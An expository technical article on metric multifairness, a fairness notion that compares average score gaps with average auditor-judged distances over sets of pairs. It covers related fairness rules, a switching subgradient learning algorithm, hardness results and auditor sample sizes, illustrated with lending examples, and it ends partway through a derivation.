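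Linear predictors can't change quickly from low to high scores. Logistic predictors can, and Rothblum and Yona extend the method to them by translating the problem into a much larger space where the constraints are approximately convex. The running time is polynomial only if the maximum steepness is a fixed constant, and it grows exponentially with that constant. For a steepness of 3 and errors of 0.1, the sample size in the proof is more than 10^58 people, so the result is purely theoretical.

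### The learner has to know the distances

The algorithm looks up one distance per sampled pair, or only 500 for 1,001 applicants. But each distance must be the true one, and Rothblum and Yona assume that the learner knows the whole distance function. They acknowledge this as a limitation where no regulator or existing score supplies the distances. Bechavod and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the distance function can evaluate the fairness of all predictors at once. They later reached the same kind of guarantee from an auditor's reports of violations.

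An unbiased panel can't replace the true distance here. The three members' answers about Ada and Ben are 0, 0 and 0.3, which average to the true distance of 0.1. If the two scores differ by exactly 0.1, the pair is fair, but with no slack, two of the three answers would make it look unfair. The average excess over the three answers is about 0.07 instead of zero. The answer that is too high can't offset the two that are too low, because an excess never falls below zero.

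## Metric multifairness compares averages over sets of pairs

The panel's errors about Ada and Ben do cancel if the learner averages the answers before comparing them with a score gap, because (0 + 0 + 0.3)/3 is exactly the true distance of 0.1. Kim and colleagues built their relaxation on averages of this kind. They collect pairs of people into sets, which they call comparisons, and check each comparison as a whole. A predictor satisfies metric multifairness if, for every comparison S in a collection C,

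E_S[ |f(x) − f(x')| ] ≤ E_S[ d(x,x') ] + τ.

E_S is the average over random pairs from the population that are in S, and τ is the slack. Scores again range from −1 to 1, and distances from 0 to 2. Comparisons may overlap, and someone must choose them in advance. The rule uses only the average distance over each S, so a lender can check it even if the auditor is wrong about every pair, as long as the errors cancel within each comparison.

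Averaging can hide a violation in a single pair, as the three applicants from the first example show. Their original score gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 average 0.33, while their distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.4. A comparison of all three pairs therefore passes, although the gap between Ada and Ben is three times their distance.

Metric multifairness is the same as the 2012 rule if τ is zero and each pair has its own comparison, containing only that pair. But a random sample will then miss most of the comparisons, so the problem of unjudged pairs comes back. Kim and colleagues therefore require each comparison to contain at least a share γ of random pairs. If γ is 0.01, 10,000 draws will put about 100 pairs or more into each comparison, enough for a rough estimate of its average distance. A pair can count towards many comparisons, so a larger collection doesn't need a separate sample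 for each one.

### Two lenders who pass the same test

Suppose 80% of group P and 40% of group Q are qualified for a loan, and the distance between two applicants is 0 if they are equally qualified and 1 otherwise. A random member of P and a random member of Q differ in qualification with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so the average distance between the groups is 0.56.

One lender looks only at group membership and gives everybody in P a score of 0.5 and everybody in Q a score of −0.06. The gap is 0.56 for every pair, so this lender passes the comparison of P with Q without any slack. Yet every qualified member of Q has a lower score than the unqualified members of P. Another lender looks only at qualifications and gives 0.5 to the qualified and −0.5 to everyone else. This lender's gap is 1 for 56% of the pairs and 0 for the rest, which also averages 0.56. The comparison of P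 with Q can't tell the two lenders apart, but narrower comparisons can:

| Comparison | Average distance | Average gap, scores by group | Average gap, scores by qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of P with all of Q | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qualified P with qualified Q | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Unqualified P with unqualified Q | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

If C contains the second comparison, the first lender fails for any slack below 0.56. The comparison is also easily large enough, since it contains 16% of all random pairs if P and Q each make up half of the population.

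In this example, the three comparisons together constrain scores as much as the exact rule does. With no slack, the second and third require all qualified applicants to share one score and all unqualified applicants to share another. The average gap between P and Q is then 0.56 times the difference between those two scores, so the first comparison limits the difference to 1, as the exact rule does. This works only because the distance is so simple and the comparisons match it exactly.

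### From an average back to single pairs

When a set S pairs very similar people, metric multifairness also limits the gaps within most individual pairs. Kim and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that if the average distance in S is at most ε, then for any p between 0 and 1, the pairwise rule holds with slack (ε + τ)/p for at least a fraction 1 − p of the pairs in S.

The proof uses only Markov's inequality. By metric multifairness, the average gap in S is at most ε + τ. Gaps are never negative, so at most a share p of the pairs can have a gap above (ε + τ)/p. Distances are never negative either, so every other pair has a gap of at most d(x,x') + (ε + τ)/p, which is the pairwise rule with the stated slack.

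With ε = 0.02, τ = 0.03 and p = 0.2, the slack is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. At least 80% of the pairs in S therefore have a score gap no more than 0.25 above their distance, on a scale that is 2 wide. Other values of p give other guarantees for the same predictor:

| Share of pairs covered | Slack in the pairwise rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1.00 |
| 97.5% | 2.00 (no restriction) |

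A reviewer of Kim and colleagues' submission to the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked what Proposition 1 means in practice. Metric multifairness allows either strong individual fairness for part of the population or slightly weaker protection for almost everyone. An average gap of 0.05 can come from a gap of 0.05 on every pair, which hardly anyone would notice, or from a gap of 2 on 2.5% of the pairs and none on the rest. The reviewer asked for an experiment to show which of these happens, and this seems the right request because the question can't be answered by mathematics alone.

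Proposition 1 is of little use when a comparison pairs very different people. The average distance between members of P and members of Q is 0.56, so with τ = 0.03, even a guarantee that covers only half of the pairs has a slack of 1.18. How well individuals are protected therefore depends on whether C contains comparisons in which most pairs are similar.

### Groups that simple rules can pick out

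The "computationally-bounded awareness" in the paper's title refers to a way of choosing C. Kim and colleagues describe a comparison as a function that takes two people's records and returns whether the pair belongs to S. They let C contain every sufficiently large comparison that functions of some limited complexity can express. One of their examples is short decision trees, which sort people by a few yes-or-no questions. Such a tree could pick out the pairs in which one applicant is a member of P, the other is a member of Q, and neither has missed a payment. Allowing more complex functions strengthens the guarantee. At the extreme, the rule would cover every large comparison that a reasonably fast program can compute, and so every large group that such a program can identify.

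Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a trick that Dwork and colleagues call "subset targeting". Suppose the owners of a steakhouse want to keep a group R away while advertising to it at the same rate as to everyone else, and 10% of people are vegetarians both inside and outside R. The owners show the advertisement to all the vegetarians in R and to 10% of the people outside R, for example only to meat-eaters. Statistical parity holds because the same share of each group sees the advertisement, but nobody in R who sees it will come.

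Comparing meat-eaters in R with meat-eaters outside R reveals the trick. If similarity is measured by taste in food, the distance between them is 0. Nobody in R sees the advertisement, while one in nine of the others do. If seeing it scores 1 and not seeing it scores −1, the average scores differ by 2/9, or about 0.22, so the owners violate metric multifairness if τ is smaller than that. Kim and colleagues admit that this choice of comparison is haphazard and would not stop other tricks. They hope that a large enough collection of comparisons will include the relevant one without anyone having to think of it.

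Such collections get large quickly. With 30 yes-or-no features, rules that combine up to three features define 34,281 groups, including the whole population. Pairing each group with itself and with every other group gives about 588 million comparisons. If every feature splits the population in half independently of the others, each comparison contains at least about 1.6% of all pairs, so all of them meet the minimum size set by γ = 0.01.

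Putting every large set of pairs into C would avoid the choice, but the lender could then be certain of complying only by giving almost everyone nearly the same score. If a panel has judged 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 people, the unjudged pairs are themselves a set containing 98% of all pairs. If the distance is arbitrary, nobody knows its average over that set, so the lender would have to keep the average score gap there below τ. When the collection is fixed in advance and is not enormous, a random sample of pairs is very unlikely to miss any comparison entirely. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of judged pairs must in general grow at least with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or the predictions become nearly useless. The natural logarithm is about 20 for the 588 million comparisons above and about 346,000 for all sets of pairs among 1,000 people.

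### Related rules for many groups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, by Michael Kearns and colleagues, introduced subgroup fairness, one of two other rules from the same period that protect a large collection of groups. In the version based on statistical parity, as Gohar and Cheng describe it, the rule multiplies the difference between a group's acceptance rate and the whole population's by the group's share of the population. The result must stay below a limit for every group in the collection. With a limit of 0.01, the acceptance rate of a group that makes up 2% of the population can be up to 50 percentage points below the population's. Metric multifairness instead applies the full requirement to every comparison in C, regardless of size, and excludes comparisons below the minimum share from C.

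Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration with Úrsula Hébert-Johnson in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017, published 2018). Multicalibration requires scores to be correct on average within each group in a collection. For example, among the members of any group to whom a lender assigns a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% must repay. The paper addresses the risk that a lender may treat a whole group alike even though an identifiable part of it is much more creditworthy than the rest. Earlier uses of calibration missed this because they checked only the protected group as a whole.

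The rules give different results for the two lenders. Suppose the qualified are exactly those who will repay, and the first lender predicts an 80% chance of repayment for everyone in P and 40% for everyone in Q. These predictions are calibrated within P and within Q but violate multicalibration once the collection includes the set of qualified members of Q, all of whom repay. Subgroup fairness with a strict limit rules out the first lender too, but it also rules out a lender who accepts exactly the qualified applicants, because the acceptance rates are then 80% in P and 40% in Q. Metric multifairness with the narrower comparisons rules out the first lender and allows a lender to score by qualification.

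| Rule | Requirement | Main information needed | Does a constant predictor pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric multifairness | Average gap at most average distance plus slack, in each comparison | Distance estimates | Yes |
| Subgroup fairness | Acceptance rate near the population's, in each group | Group membership | Yes |
| Multicalibration | Scores match outcomes on average, in each group | Actual outcomes | Only if the score is right on average for every group |
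| Approximate metric-fairness | At most a share α of random pairs unfair | True distances | Yes |

Multicalibration relies on recorded outcomes, so it can't correct for outcomes that result from discrimination. A distance can correct for them if the auditor takes the discrimination into account.

Approximate metric-fairness, which needs no list, also limits the average gap in large comparisons. Suppose α = 0.01, the slack is 0.05, and scores range from 0 to 1. In any comparison that contains 10% of all pairs, at most a tenth of the pairs can be unfair, so the average gap exceeds the average distance by at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. A comparison that contains only 1% of all pairs has no guarantee, since every pair in it may be unfair. So approximate metric-fairness is the stricter rule only if the comparisons in C are much larger than α. The lender who scored 100 minority applicants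 far below 45 equally creditworthy others complied with α = 0.01, since these pairs were only 0.9% of the total. The average distance between the two groups is 0 and the average gap is 0.7, so the lender fails metric multifairness if γ is 0.005 and C includes this comparison.

Later authors mostly treat metric multifairness as closer to group fairness. Bechavod and colleagues call it a "group-fairness relaxation of individual fairness". Gohar and Cheng list it among the notions of intersectional fairness, which concern people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, again calls it a group relaxation and describes the auditor as supplying distances between groups. This is slightly inaccurate because the auditor judges pairs of people and the learner computes the group averages. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing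 Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, instead credit Kim and colleagues with reducing the number of distances that individual fairness requires. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, most researchers still study group and individual fairness largely in isolation, so few have followed Kim and colleagues in trying to connect the two.

The label "group-level" seems right for the guarantee that metric multifairness provides, but it fits the auditor's task less well, because the auditor still has to judge how different individual people are.

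### Distant pairs can make up for close ones

Within a comparison, a lender can treat similar people very differently and offset this by treating different people alike, as the first lender does with P and Q. This can happen even between two groups with identical qualifications. If half of each group is qualified, the average distance between members of the two groups is 0.5, so a lender can pass the broad comparison by giving everyone in P a score of 0.25 and everyone in Q a score of −0.25. The exact rule would require these groups to have equal average scores, because the Earthmover distance between them is zero.

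In an example from Kim and colleagues, a predictor passes metric multifairness despite badly violating the exact rule. They split a population at random into two halves, with distance 0 between people in the same half and 2 between people in different halves. A coin toss then decides whether each person's correct label is 1 or −1. An exactly fair predictor has to give everyone in the same half the same score, so it is right only about half of the time. The perfect predictor gives each person their correct label, so it often gives different scores to people at distance 0. But in any comparison chosen before the random split, about half of the pairs are in different halves and about half have different labels, so the average distance and the average gap in scores are both about 1. If a little slack is allowed, the perfect predictor therefore passes unless C is exponentially large.

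Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage, since their rule allows much more accurate predictions. It is at least as much a warning, because a quarter of all pairs consist of two people at distance 0 with scores of 1 and −1. Approximate metric-fairness with α = 0.01 would forbid this, but their rule allows it because no comparison in C picks out similar people.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and offer a stronger rule, which limits the average excess over all random pairs:

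E[ max(0, |f(x) − f(x')| − d(x,x')) ] ≤ τγ.

An excess is never negative, so one pair can't offset another's excess. The stronger rule therefore implies metric multifairness for every comparison with a share of at least γ, whether or not it is in C. Even if all the excess falls within one such comparison, the average excess there is at most τγ/γ = τ. Rothblum and Yona limit the same quantity in their algorithm for linear predictors.

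The stronger rule loses the benefit of unbiased answers, however, because errors in the distances don't cancel in an average excess. Kim and colleagues assume exact distances for this rule, and they can learn it from a limited sample only for linear predictors with few features. If the predictor can give each person any score, the learner needs nearly every distance. Metric multifairness can use noisy estimates because it compares averages, which is also the source of its weakness. A lender with an imperfect panel can reduce this weakness by adding narrower comparisons to C, but can't remove it.

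### Small groups and single people

Kim and colleagues accept that metric multifairness protects only large groups that rules in C can identify, and that it is clearly weaker than the exact rule. With γ = 0.01, C can include a comparison between a group and everyone else if the group makes up just over 0.5% of the population. But two groups of equal size must each make up about 7% before C can include a comparison between them. The most informative comparisons, between a small minority and the few outsiders who resemble it, are the first to fall below the minimum. A regulator could partly avoid this by drawing extra pairs from a minority it wants to protect, since the limit comes from the number of judged pairs in each comparison.

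This doesn't help an individual such as Ben. Bechavod objects that group notions give individuals no meaningful guarantee because they constrain only averages over many people. The objection also applies to metric multifairness, except where Proposition 1 gives a useful bound. Even then, nobody can know whether a particular pair is protected. Olson and colleagues make a similar complaint about multicalibration in personalized medicine. They argue that raising the predicted chance of pneumonia for every patient from an underserved group makes no sense, because the prediction should depend on the individual X-ray.

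Kim and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that large groups can provide evidence when individual decisions don't. Outsiders often see only a lender's yes-or-no decisions. Different decisions for Ada and Ben don't prove that the lender treated them differently, since both may have had the same chance of acceptance. The first lender's scores of 0.5 and −0.06 correspond to acceptance chances of 75% and 47%. If a critic finds these acceptance rates among the qualified members of P and Q, the average scores must differ by 0.56, so the average gap is at least 0.56. Since the average distance is zero, the critic has shown a violation without seeing any scores. This explains why a regulator might have to work with groups, but it doesn't excuse a lender who knows its own scores for treating Ben badly.

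### Who chooses the comparisons

Kim and colleagues treat the choice of C mainly as a choice of how much computation to allow. No one has to list the groups that deserve protection, and a group can benefit even if no law mentions it. Gohar and Cheng warn that notions of this kind arbitrarily limit the groups to those an algorithm can find efficiently, and so risk repeating the gerrymandering they are meant to prevent, in which a predictor looks fair on the chosen groups but is unfair on others. They want more people to have a say in the design. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) raises a similar concern about multicalibration, that groups outside the chosen collection may be overlooked. It instead looks for groups that a trained model has implicitly learned.

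The two approaches can be combined, because a regulator can start from all short decision trees and add any comparison that an affected group requests. Each addition requires very few extra distances, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of C. It is harder to judge whether a particular collection is good enough. Reviewers of the paper by Kim and colleagues asked for concrete examples of collections and the guarantees they would imply, and several wanted experiments on real data. Proposition 1 suggests evaluating a collection by estimating how many of its comparisons have a small average distance and how much of the population those comparisons cover.

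The collection also depends on what the records contain, because a rule that picks out a comparison can use only recorded features, even if the auditor knows more about people than the lender does. If the lender's data don't show who belongs to P and Q, no decision tree can compare the qualified members of the two groups directly. Postcodes or first names may identify them roughly, but the comparison will then include other people and dilute the gap. A regulator that wants the exact comparison would have to hold the group labels and run this check itself.

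## How a fair predictor is learned from sampled distances

Once a regulator has chosen the comparisons, the lender has to find the most accurate predictor that satisfies all of them. Kim and colleagues do this with switching subgradient descent, a method they take from Yurii Nesterov. It changes a predictor in many small steps, each of which makes it either fairer or more accurate. A common alternative is to add a penalty for unfairness to the loss, but then somebody has to choose its size. In *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that small penalties leave the constraints violated and large ones hinder training. They trace switching methods, which need no penalty, to work by Polyak in 1967.

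### Steps towards fairness and steps towards accuracy

The method learns linear predictors with n features, and each feature's weight lies between −B and B. Write w for the list of weights and f_w for the resulting predictor. The residual of a comparison S is its average prediction gap minus its average distance:

R_S(w) = E_S[ |f_w(x) − f_w(x')| ] − E_S[ d(x,x') ].

A predictor satisfies metric multifairness if no comparison in C has a residual above τ. The lender who scored only by group had a residual of 0 on the comparison of all of P with all of Q, but 0.56 on the comparison of the qualified members of P with those of Q.

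The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Estimate the residual of every comparison in C.
3. If any estimate exceeds 4τ/5, pick one such comparison and change the weights slightly to reduce its average gap.
4. If none does, save a copy of the weights, and then change them slightly to reduce the prediction loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and return the average of the saved weights.

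In the simplest example, a lender can freely change the scores of two applicants. An existing model gives Dina 0.6 and Eli 0.1, but the true distance between them is 0. With a slack τ of 0.1, the gap between their scores must shrink from 0.5 to at most 0.1. If the loss is the average squared change from the model's scores, the best permitted scores are 0.4 for Dina and 0.3 for Eli, because the loss is lowest when the change is split equally. Moving both scores by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, while moving only Dina's score by 0.4 gives 0.08.

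With the step sizes that Kim and colleagues prescribe, the algorithm does the following, if it starts from the model's scores and knows the distance exactly:

| Iteration | Dina | Eli | Gap | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.500 | Narrow the gap |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | Narrow the gap |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0 | Save, then reduce the loss |
| 7 | 0.359 | 0.341 | 0.018 | Save, then reduce the loss |
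| 10 | 0.384 | 0.316 | 0.067 | Save, then reduce the loss |
| 11 | 0.391 | 0.309 | 0.082 | Narrow the gap |
| 12 | 0.341 | 0.359 | 0.018 | Save, then reduce the loss |

The method reaches the best scores, 0.4 and 0.3, at iteration 5, but it keeps narrowing the gap between them because 0.1 is above the threshold of 0.08. The scores then move back and forth, and the average of the saved scores settles at about 0.36 and 0.34. This is fairer than the rule requires and a little less accurate than it allows. Kim and colleagues note that any standard convex solver could replace their method, and for two people it would find 0.4 and 0.3 directly.

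### Why the result is fair

The threshold is 4τ/5, not τ, because the lender can only estimate the residuals. The algorithm saves a set of weights only if every estimated residual is at most 4τ/5. If every estimate is within τ/5 of the truth, every true residual is then at most 4τ/5 + τ/5 = τ, so each saved predictor satisfies metric multifairness. With τ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.08 and the allowance for error is 0.02.

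The algorithm returns the average of the saved predictors, so the proof must also bound the residual of that average. When a lender averages several linear predictors, the score gap between two people is at most the average of their gaps under the separate predictors. (It can be smaller, because one predictor may score Dina higher and another may score Eli higher.) The average distance in a comparison is the same for every predictor. The residual is therefore convex, meaning that the residual of the average is at most the average of the residuals, which is at most τ. This holds for every comparison at once.

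### Why the result is accurate

Kim and colleagues measure accuracy against w*, the best linear predictor that satisfies every comparison with no slack. Their proof tracks how far the current weights are from w*.

Suppose the algorithm finds an estimated residual above 4τ/5. The true residual is then above 3τ/5, while w* has a residual of at most 0 on the same comparison. By convexity, a small enough step that reduces the residual also brings the weights closer to w*. The step size is τ/M², where M is an upper bound on the length of the vector that gives the direction. Half the squared distance to w* falls by at least

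(3τ/5) · (τ/M²) − τ²/(2M²) = τ²/(10M²)

on average. The first term is the progress, and the second is the most that the step can lose by overshooting. Half the squared distance can never exceed 2B²n, so the algorithm can't go on making corrections forever without saving anything.

A step that reduces the loss also brings the weights closer to w*, as long as the loss at the current weights is clearly higher than at w*. So the saved predictors can't stay much less accurate than w* for long either, because the distance to w* would keep shrinking and eventually have to fall below zero.

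Theorem 2 of Kim and colleagues turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method satisfies metric multifairness and comes within O(τ) of the loss of w* after

O( B² n² · ln(n/δ) / τ² )

iterations. Their proof gives explicit constants. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes that runs from 0 to 2 here, the final loss is at most 0.3τ above that of w*. With 30 features, B = 1, τ = 0.1 and 95% certainty, the bound is about 2.7 billion iterations. This is a worst case, and in practice a lender would probably stop much earlier.

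Every exactly fair linear predictor satisfies all the comparisons without slack, so the learned predictor is at least nearly as accurate as the best exactly fair linear predictor. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned predictor will match the accuracy of one that uses all the slack, as the scores of 0.4 and 0.3 do.

The restriction to linear predictors is less limiting than it seems, because the lender can add products of features as new features. For example, adding all 435 products of two different features to the original 30 lets the predictor treat a missed payment differently for people with high and low incomes. This increases the number of features to 465 and raises the bound on the number of iterations by a factor of about 320.

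### One set of judgements for every iteration

The method is usable only because its 2.7 billion iterations don't each need new answers from a panel. The residual is a difference of two averages, and only the first depends on the predictor. The second, the average distance in S, is the same whatever the weights are, so the lender can estimate it once for each comparison before training starts and look it up every time it checks that comparison.

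The average gap changes with the weights, but the lender can estimate it without any judgements by drawing random pairs of applicants, scoring them with the current predictor and averaging the gaps between their scores. If each of the two averages is accurate to within τ/10, the residual is accurate to within τ/5.

The corrections themselves don't use distances at all. To reduce the average gap in S, the algorithm can draw one random pair from S and compute

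sign( f_w(x) − f_w(x') ) · (x − x').

The gradient of the gap between the two scores has one number per feature, and moving the weights w a little in the opposite direction brings the scores closer together. Averaging the gradient over random pairs from S gives a direction that reduces the residual of S. The distance doesn't appear in the gradient because it doesn't depend on w. The auditor's answers therefore determine only whether a comparison needs a correction, not what the correction is. Steps that reduce the loss need only a random applicant and that applicant's outcome.

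The learner can reuse the stored averages throughout training because an error in one of them shifts the limit for one comparison by the same amount for every predictor. The learner can gain at most that amount, however long it searches, so the number of judgements depends on the size of C but not on the number of iterations. Reusing data is often riskier, because a learner may exploit the quirks of its sample. Rothblum and Yona, by contrast, needed a guarantee that held for every predictor in the class at once.

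Upadhyay and colleagues study switching methods that estimate the constraint from a small new sample in every round. They prove that the guarantee then contains an error that doesn't vanish, however many rounds there are. They address this by carrying information over from earlier rounds. For metric multifairness, a lender can instead pool all the judgements at the start.

The stronger rule, which limits the average excess over all pairs, lacks this advantage. Whether a pair has an excess depends on both its distance and its current score gap, so the algorithm needs distances to compute the corrections as well as to check the rule. Kim and colleagues' version draws new distances at every iteration.

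### Correcting the scores of an existing model

The example of Dina and Eli is a small case of what Kim and colleagues call post-processing. A lender whose model is accurate but may be unfair treats the model's scores as the correct answers and looks for the closest scores that satisfy metric multifairness. The same algorithm does this if each person gets their own feature, so that the linear predictor for N people has N features and each weight is one person's score.

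Post-processing doesn't require the model's training data or access to its inner workings. The new scores don't have to follow a formula, so they can be at least as accurate on these N people as those of any linear predictor that meets the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues also suggest post-processing for cases where the model's builder can't be trusted. For example, an advertising platform could let a steakhouse choose its audience and then correct the result before showing the ads.

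The number of iterations doesn't have to grow with N. Kim and colleagues show that O(1/(γτ²)) iterations are enough if the algorithm computes each correction from all the pairs in a comparison instead of from one random pair. But each iteration then takes longer, because it may involve all N² pairs.

The main limitation of post-processing is that it produces a list of scores, not a rule. If Fay applies next week, the list has no score for her. The lender could use the old model's score, but nothing then limits the gap between her and Dina. If the model gives Fay 0.6 and she is at distance 0 from Dina, the gap is about 0.24, because Dina's score is now 0.36. Rerunning the algorithm with Fay included would solve this, but it might change Dina's and Eli's scores after the lender has acted on them. A linear predictor avoids the problem because its weights can score anyone, and the lender checks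 it on random pairs from the whole population. Post-processing therefore suits a fixed pool, such as one year's applicants to a college, much better than a bank's daily applications.

### Searching a huge collection

Step 2 of the algorithm checks every comparison in C. Even at a microsecond each, checking the collection of 588 million comparisons based on 30 features would take almost ten minutes per iteration, or about 50,000 years for 2.7 billion iterations. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of C, while the number of judgements grows only with the logarithm of that size.

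The algorithm only has to find one comparison that is clearly in violation, or establish that there is none, so it doesn't need every residual. Kim and colleagues show that this search is a form of agnostic learning. An agnostic learner receives examples with numerical labels and looks for a function that correlates with the labels almost as well as the best function in some fixed class. "Agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume any function in the class fits the labels well. The correlation of a function h with labels v is E[h · v], the average of their product.

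In this case each example is a pair of people, and its label is its score gap minus its distance:

v(x,x') = |f(x) − f(x')| − d(x,x').

Each comparison S becomes a function c_S that is +1 for pairs in S and −1 for all other pairs. Write ρ for the average label over all pairs, and Pr[S] for the probability that a random pair is in S. Then

E[ c_S · v ] = 2 · Pr[S] · R_S − ρ.

Since ρ is the same for every comparison, the ones with large residuals and many pairs have the highest correlations. For the lender who scores by group, with P and Q each half of the population, ρ is −0.20, which gives:

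| Comparison | Share of all pairs | Residual | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of P with all of Q | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Unqualified P with unqualified Q | 6% | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Qualified P with qualified Q | 16% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

A learner that looks for high correlations will therefore be led to the qualified members of P and Q, even without instructions to look for them.

The learner may return a function h outside C, with values between −1 and 1. The algorithm gives each pair a weight of (h + 1)/2 and reduces the weighted average gap. If some comparison has a residual above τ, its correlation is above 2γτ − ρ. A learner accurate to within γτ returns a function with a correlation of at least γτ − ρ, and the average of weight times label is at least γτ/2, which is enough for the correction to make progress. If the average is below γτ/2, no comparison in C has a residual above τ, and the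 lender can move on to reducing the loss.

The lender doesn't know the true distances, so it has to use the panel's estimates in the labels. Kim and colleagues use the true distance in their proof, but unbiased estimates work too. Ada and Ben's original score gap is 0.3, and the panel's possible distance estimates for them are 0, 0 and 0.3. The labels are then 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.2, the gap minus the true distance of 0.1. A correlation is an average of labels multiplied by values of h that don't depend on the panel's errors, so its expected value is the same as with the true distances. Noise makes the correlation harder to estimate, but it doesn't favor one comparison over another. Bias could, for example if the panel exaggerated the distances between the qualified members of P and Q.

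The method has drawbacks of its own. With γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the learner must be accurate to within 0.001, and it may need many judged pairs beyond those used for the stored averages. The bound on the running time also grows by a factor of 1/γ², or 10,000, because each correction may make less progress. The accuracy guarantee is weaker too, because it now measures the learned predictor only against predictors that satisfy every comparison the learner could have returned. There may be many more of these comparisons than C contains.

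### Collections that no fast algorithm can search

This helps only if a fast agnostic learner for C exists. Kim and colleagues call agnostic learning "a notoriously hard computational problem". They cite fast methods for small decision trees, but these require all records to be equally common and let the learner choose its own examples, so the lender would have to ask the panel about pairs the learner picks instead of random ones. Subgroup fairness and multicalibration face a similar difficulty, since according to Gohar and Cheng they lead to a problem equivalent to a weak form of agnostic learning.

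Kim and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can find near-optimal metric multifair scores for every collection C and every distance. An efficient algorithm here is one that runs in time polynomial in the logarithm of the size of C. Such an algorithm could tell pseudorandom data from coin tosses, as in Rothblum and Yona's proof about the exact rule.

In the construction, one third of the people belong to a group X and the rest to a group Y. The correct score is 0 for everyone in X and 1 for everyone in Y. A hidden rule marks about half of X. The distance from a person in X to anyone in Y is 0 if the rule marks that person and 2 otherwise. The hidden rule may come from a large family of pseudorandom functions, which no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. For each rule in the family, C contains a comparison between the people that rule marks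 and all of Y.

If the hidden rule belongs to the family, C contains the comparison between the marked people and Y, and the average distance in that comparison is 0. The marked people must then have almost the same average score as Y, which is close to 1, although their correct score is 0. They make up a sixth of the population, so the average error is about 1/6, or slightly less because of the slack. If coin tosses decided the marks instead, every comparison in C contains about as many marked as unmarked people, so its average distance is about 1. This allows scores of 0 and 1, and the error can be close to zero. A fast algorithm that always found near-optimal scores could therefore distinguish marks made by the hidden rule from marks made by coin tosses, which by assumption no fast algorithm can do.

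Under stronger cryptographic assumptions, the running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the size of C. Exhaustive search is then roughly the best general method, though another method might have a smaller exponent.

Like the earlier hardness result, this one uses an artificial distance and does not show that particular collections are hard to check. A lender with a few thousand comparisons can check them all. For larger collections, it may have to use a heuristic, a search method without a guarantee. Kim and colleagues report that Michael Kearns and his co-authors had good results with heuristics for subgroup fairness. But a heuristic can miss a violation, and the lender would then declare an unfair predictor fair. False alarms are easy to catch, because a moderate number of judged pairs from the comparison in question will confirm or refute a suspected violation.

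### No known implementation

Kim and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and report no experiments. They call tests with different distances and collections "an exciting direction for future research". Eight years later, metric multifairness still seems to have no published implementation. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) summarizes the proposal as a way to use unbiased distance estimates, but its experiments concern a different notion of fairness.

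Researchers have tried switching methods with other fairness rules. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, implemented a more recent version and several competing methods for neural networks trained on US census data. Their constraints limit how far each group's prediction loss may be from the average over groups. The software can define up to 5.7 billion groups, so large collections are at least easy to specify. But Kliachkin and colleagues point out that no existing algorithm has guarantees for such a general problem. The proof for metric multifairness doesn't cover neural networks either, because the residual is no longer convex in the weights. Upadhyay and colleagues tested switching with a fairness constraint on Adult, a standard income dataset. They found that the method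 balanced accuracy and the constraint better when it carried over constraint estimates from earlier rounds.

Neither experiment involves distances between people, and the usual datasets don't contain any. A researcher could still run a first test without a panel by inventing a distance function for an existing dataset, adding unbiased noise to it, and training on the noisy distances. Since the true distances would be known, the test could also measure whether the remaining unfairness is spread over many pairs or concentrated on a few.

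## How accurate the auditor's estimates must be

Metric multifairness uses only average distances, so random mistakes in the auditor's answers cancel if the sample is large enough. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias or an error that one auditor repeats on every pair. A real lender has to decide how many answers to pay for, and a researcher experimenting with invented distances would have to decide how many noisy answers to simulate.

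### The access model

Kim and colleagues assume that the learner receives a list of judged pairs. Each entry contains a randomly drawn pair of people and the auditor's answer Δ, a number between 0 and 2. The entries are independent, and for every pair, Δ is an unbiased estimate of the true distance d. The learner can't choose the pairs and may never have enough information to reconstruct d. A regulator may decide how often each kind of pair appears, so the proportions need not match those in the general population.

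Under these assumptions, the number of judged pairs that the learner needs is at most

N = Õ( ln(|C|/δ) / (γτ²) ),

where |C| is the number of comparisons, δ the failure probability, γ the minimum share and τ the slack. Õ leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For infinite collections, a measure of their flexibility takes the place of ln|C|.

The paper proves this formula and a lower bound, but it gives no explicit numbers and doesn't analyze biased or dependent answers. The constants, examples and error analysis below are additions that use only the paper's definitions and standard statistics.

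### How many pairs it takes to cancel noise

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded numbers is far from its expected value. For s answers between 0 and 2 about random pairs from a comparison S, the chance that their average misses the true average distance by more than t is at most

2 · exp(−s·t²/2).

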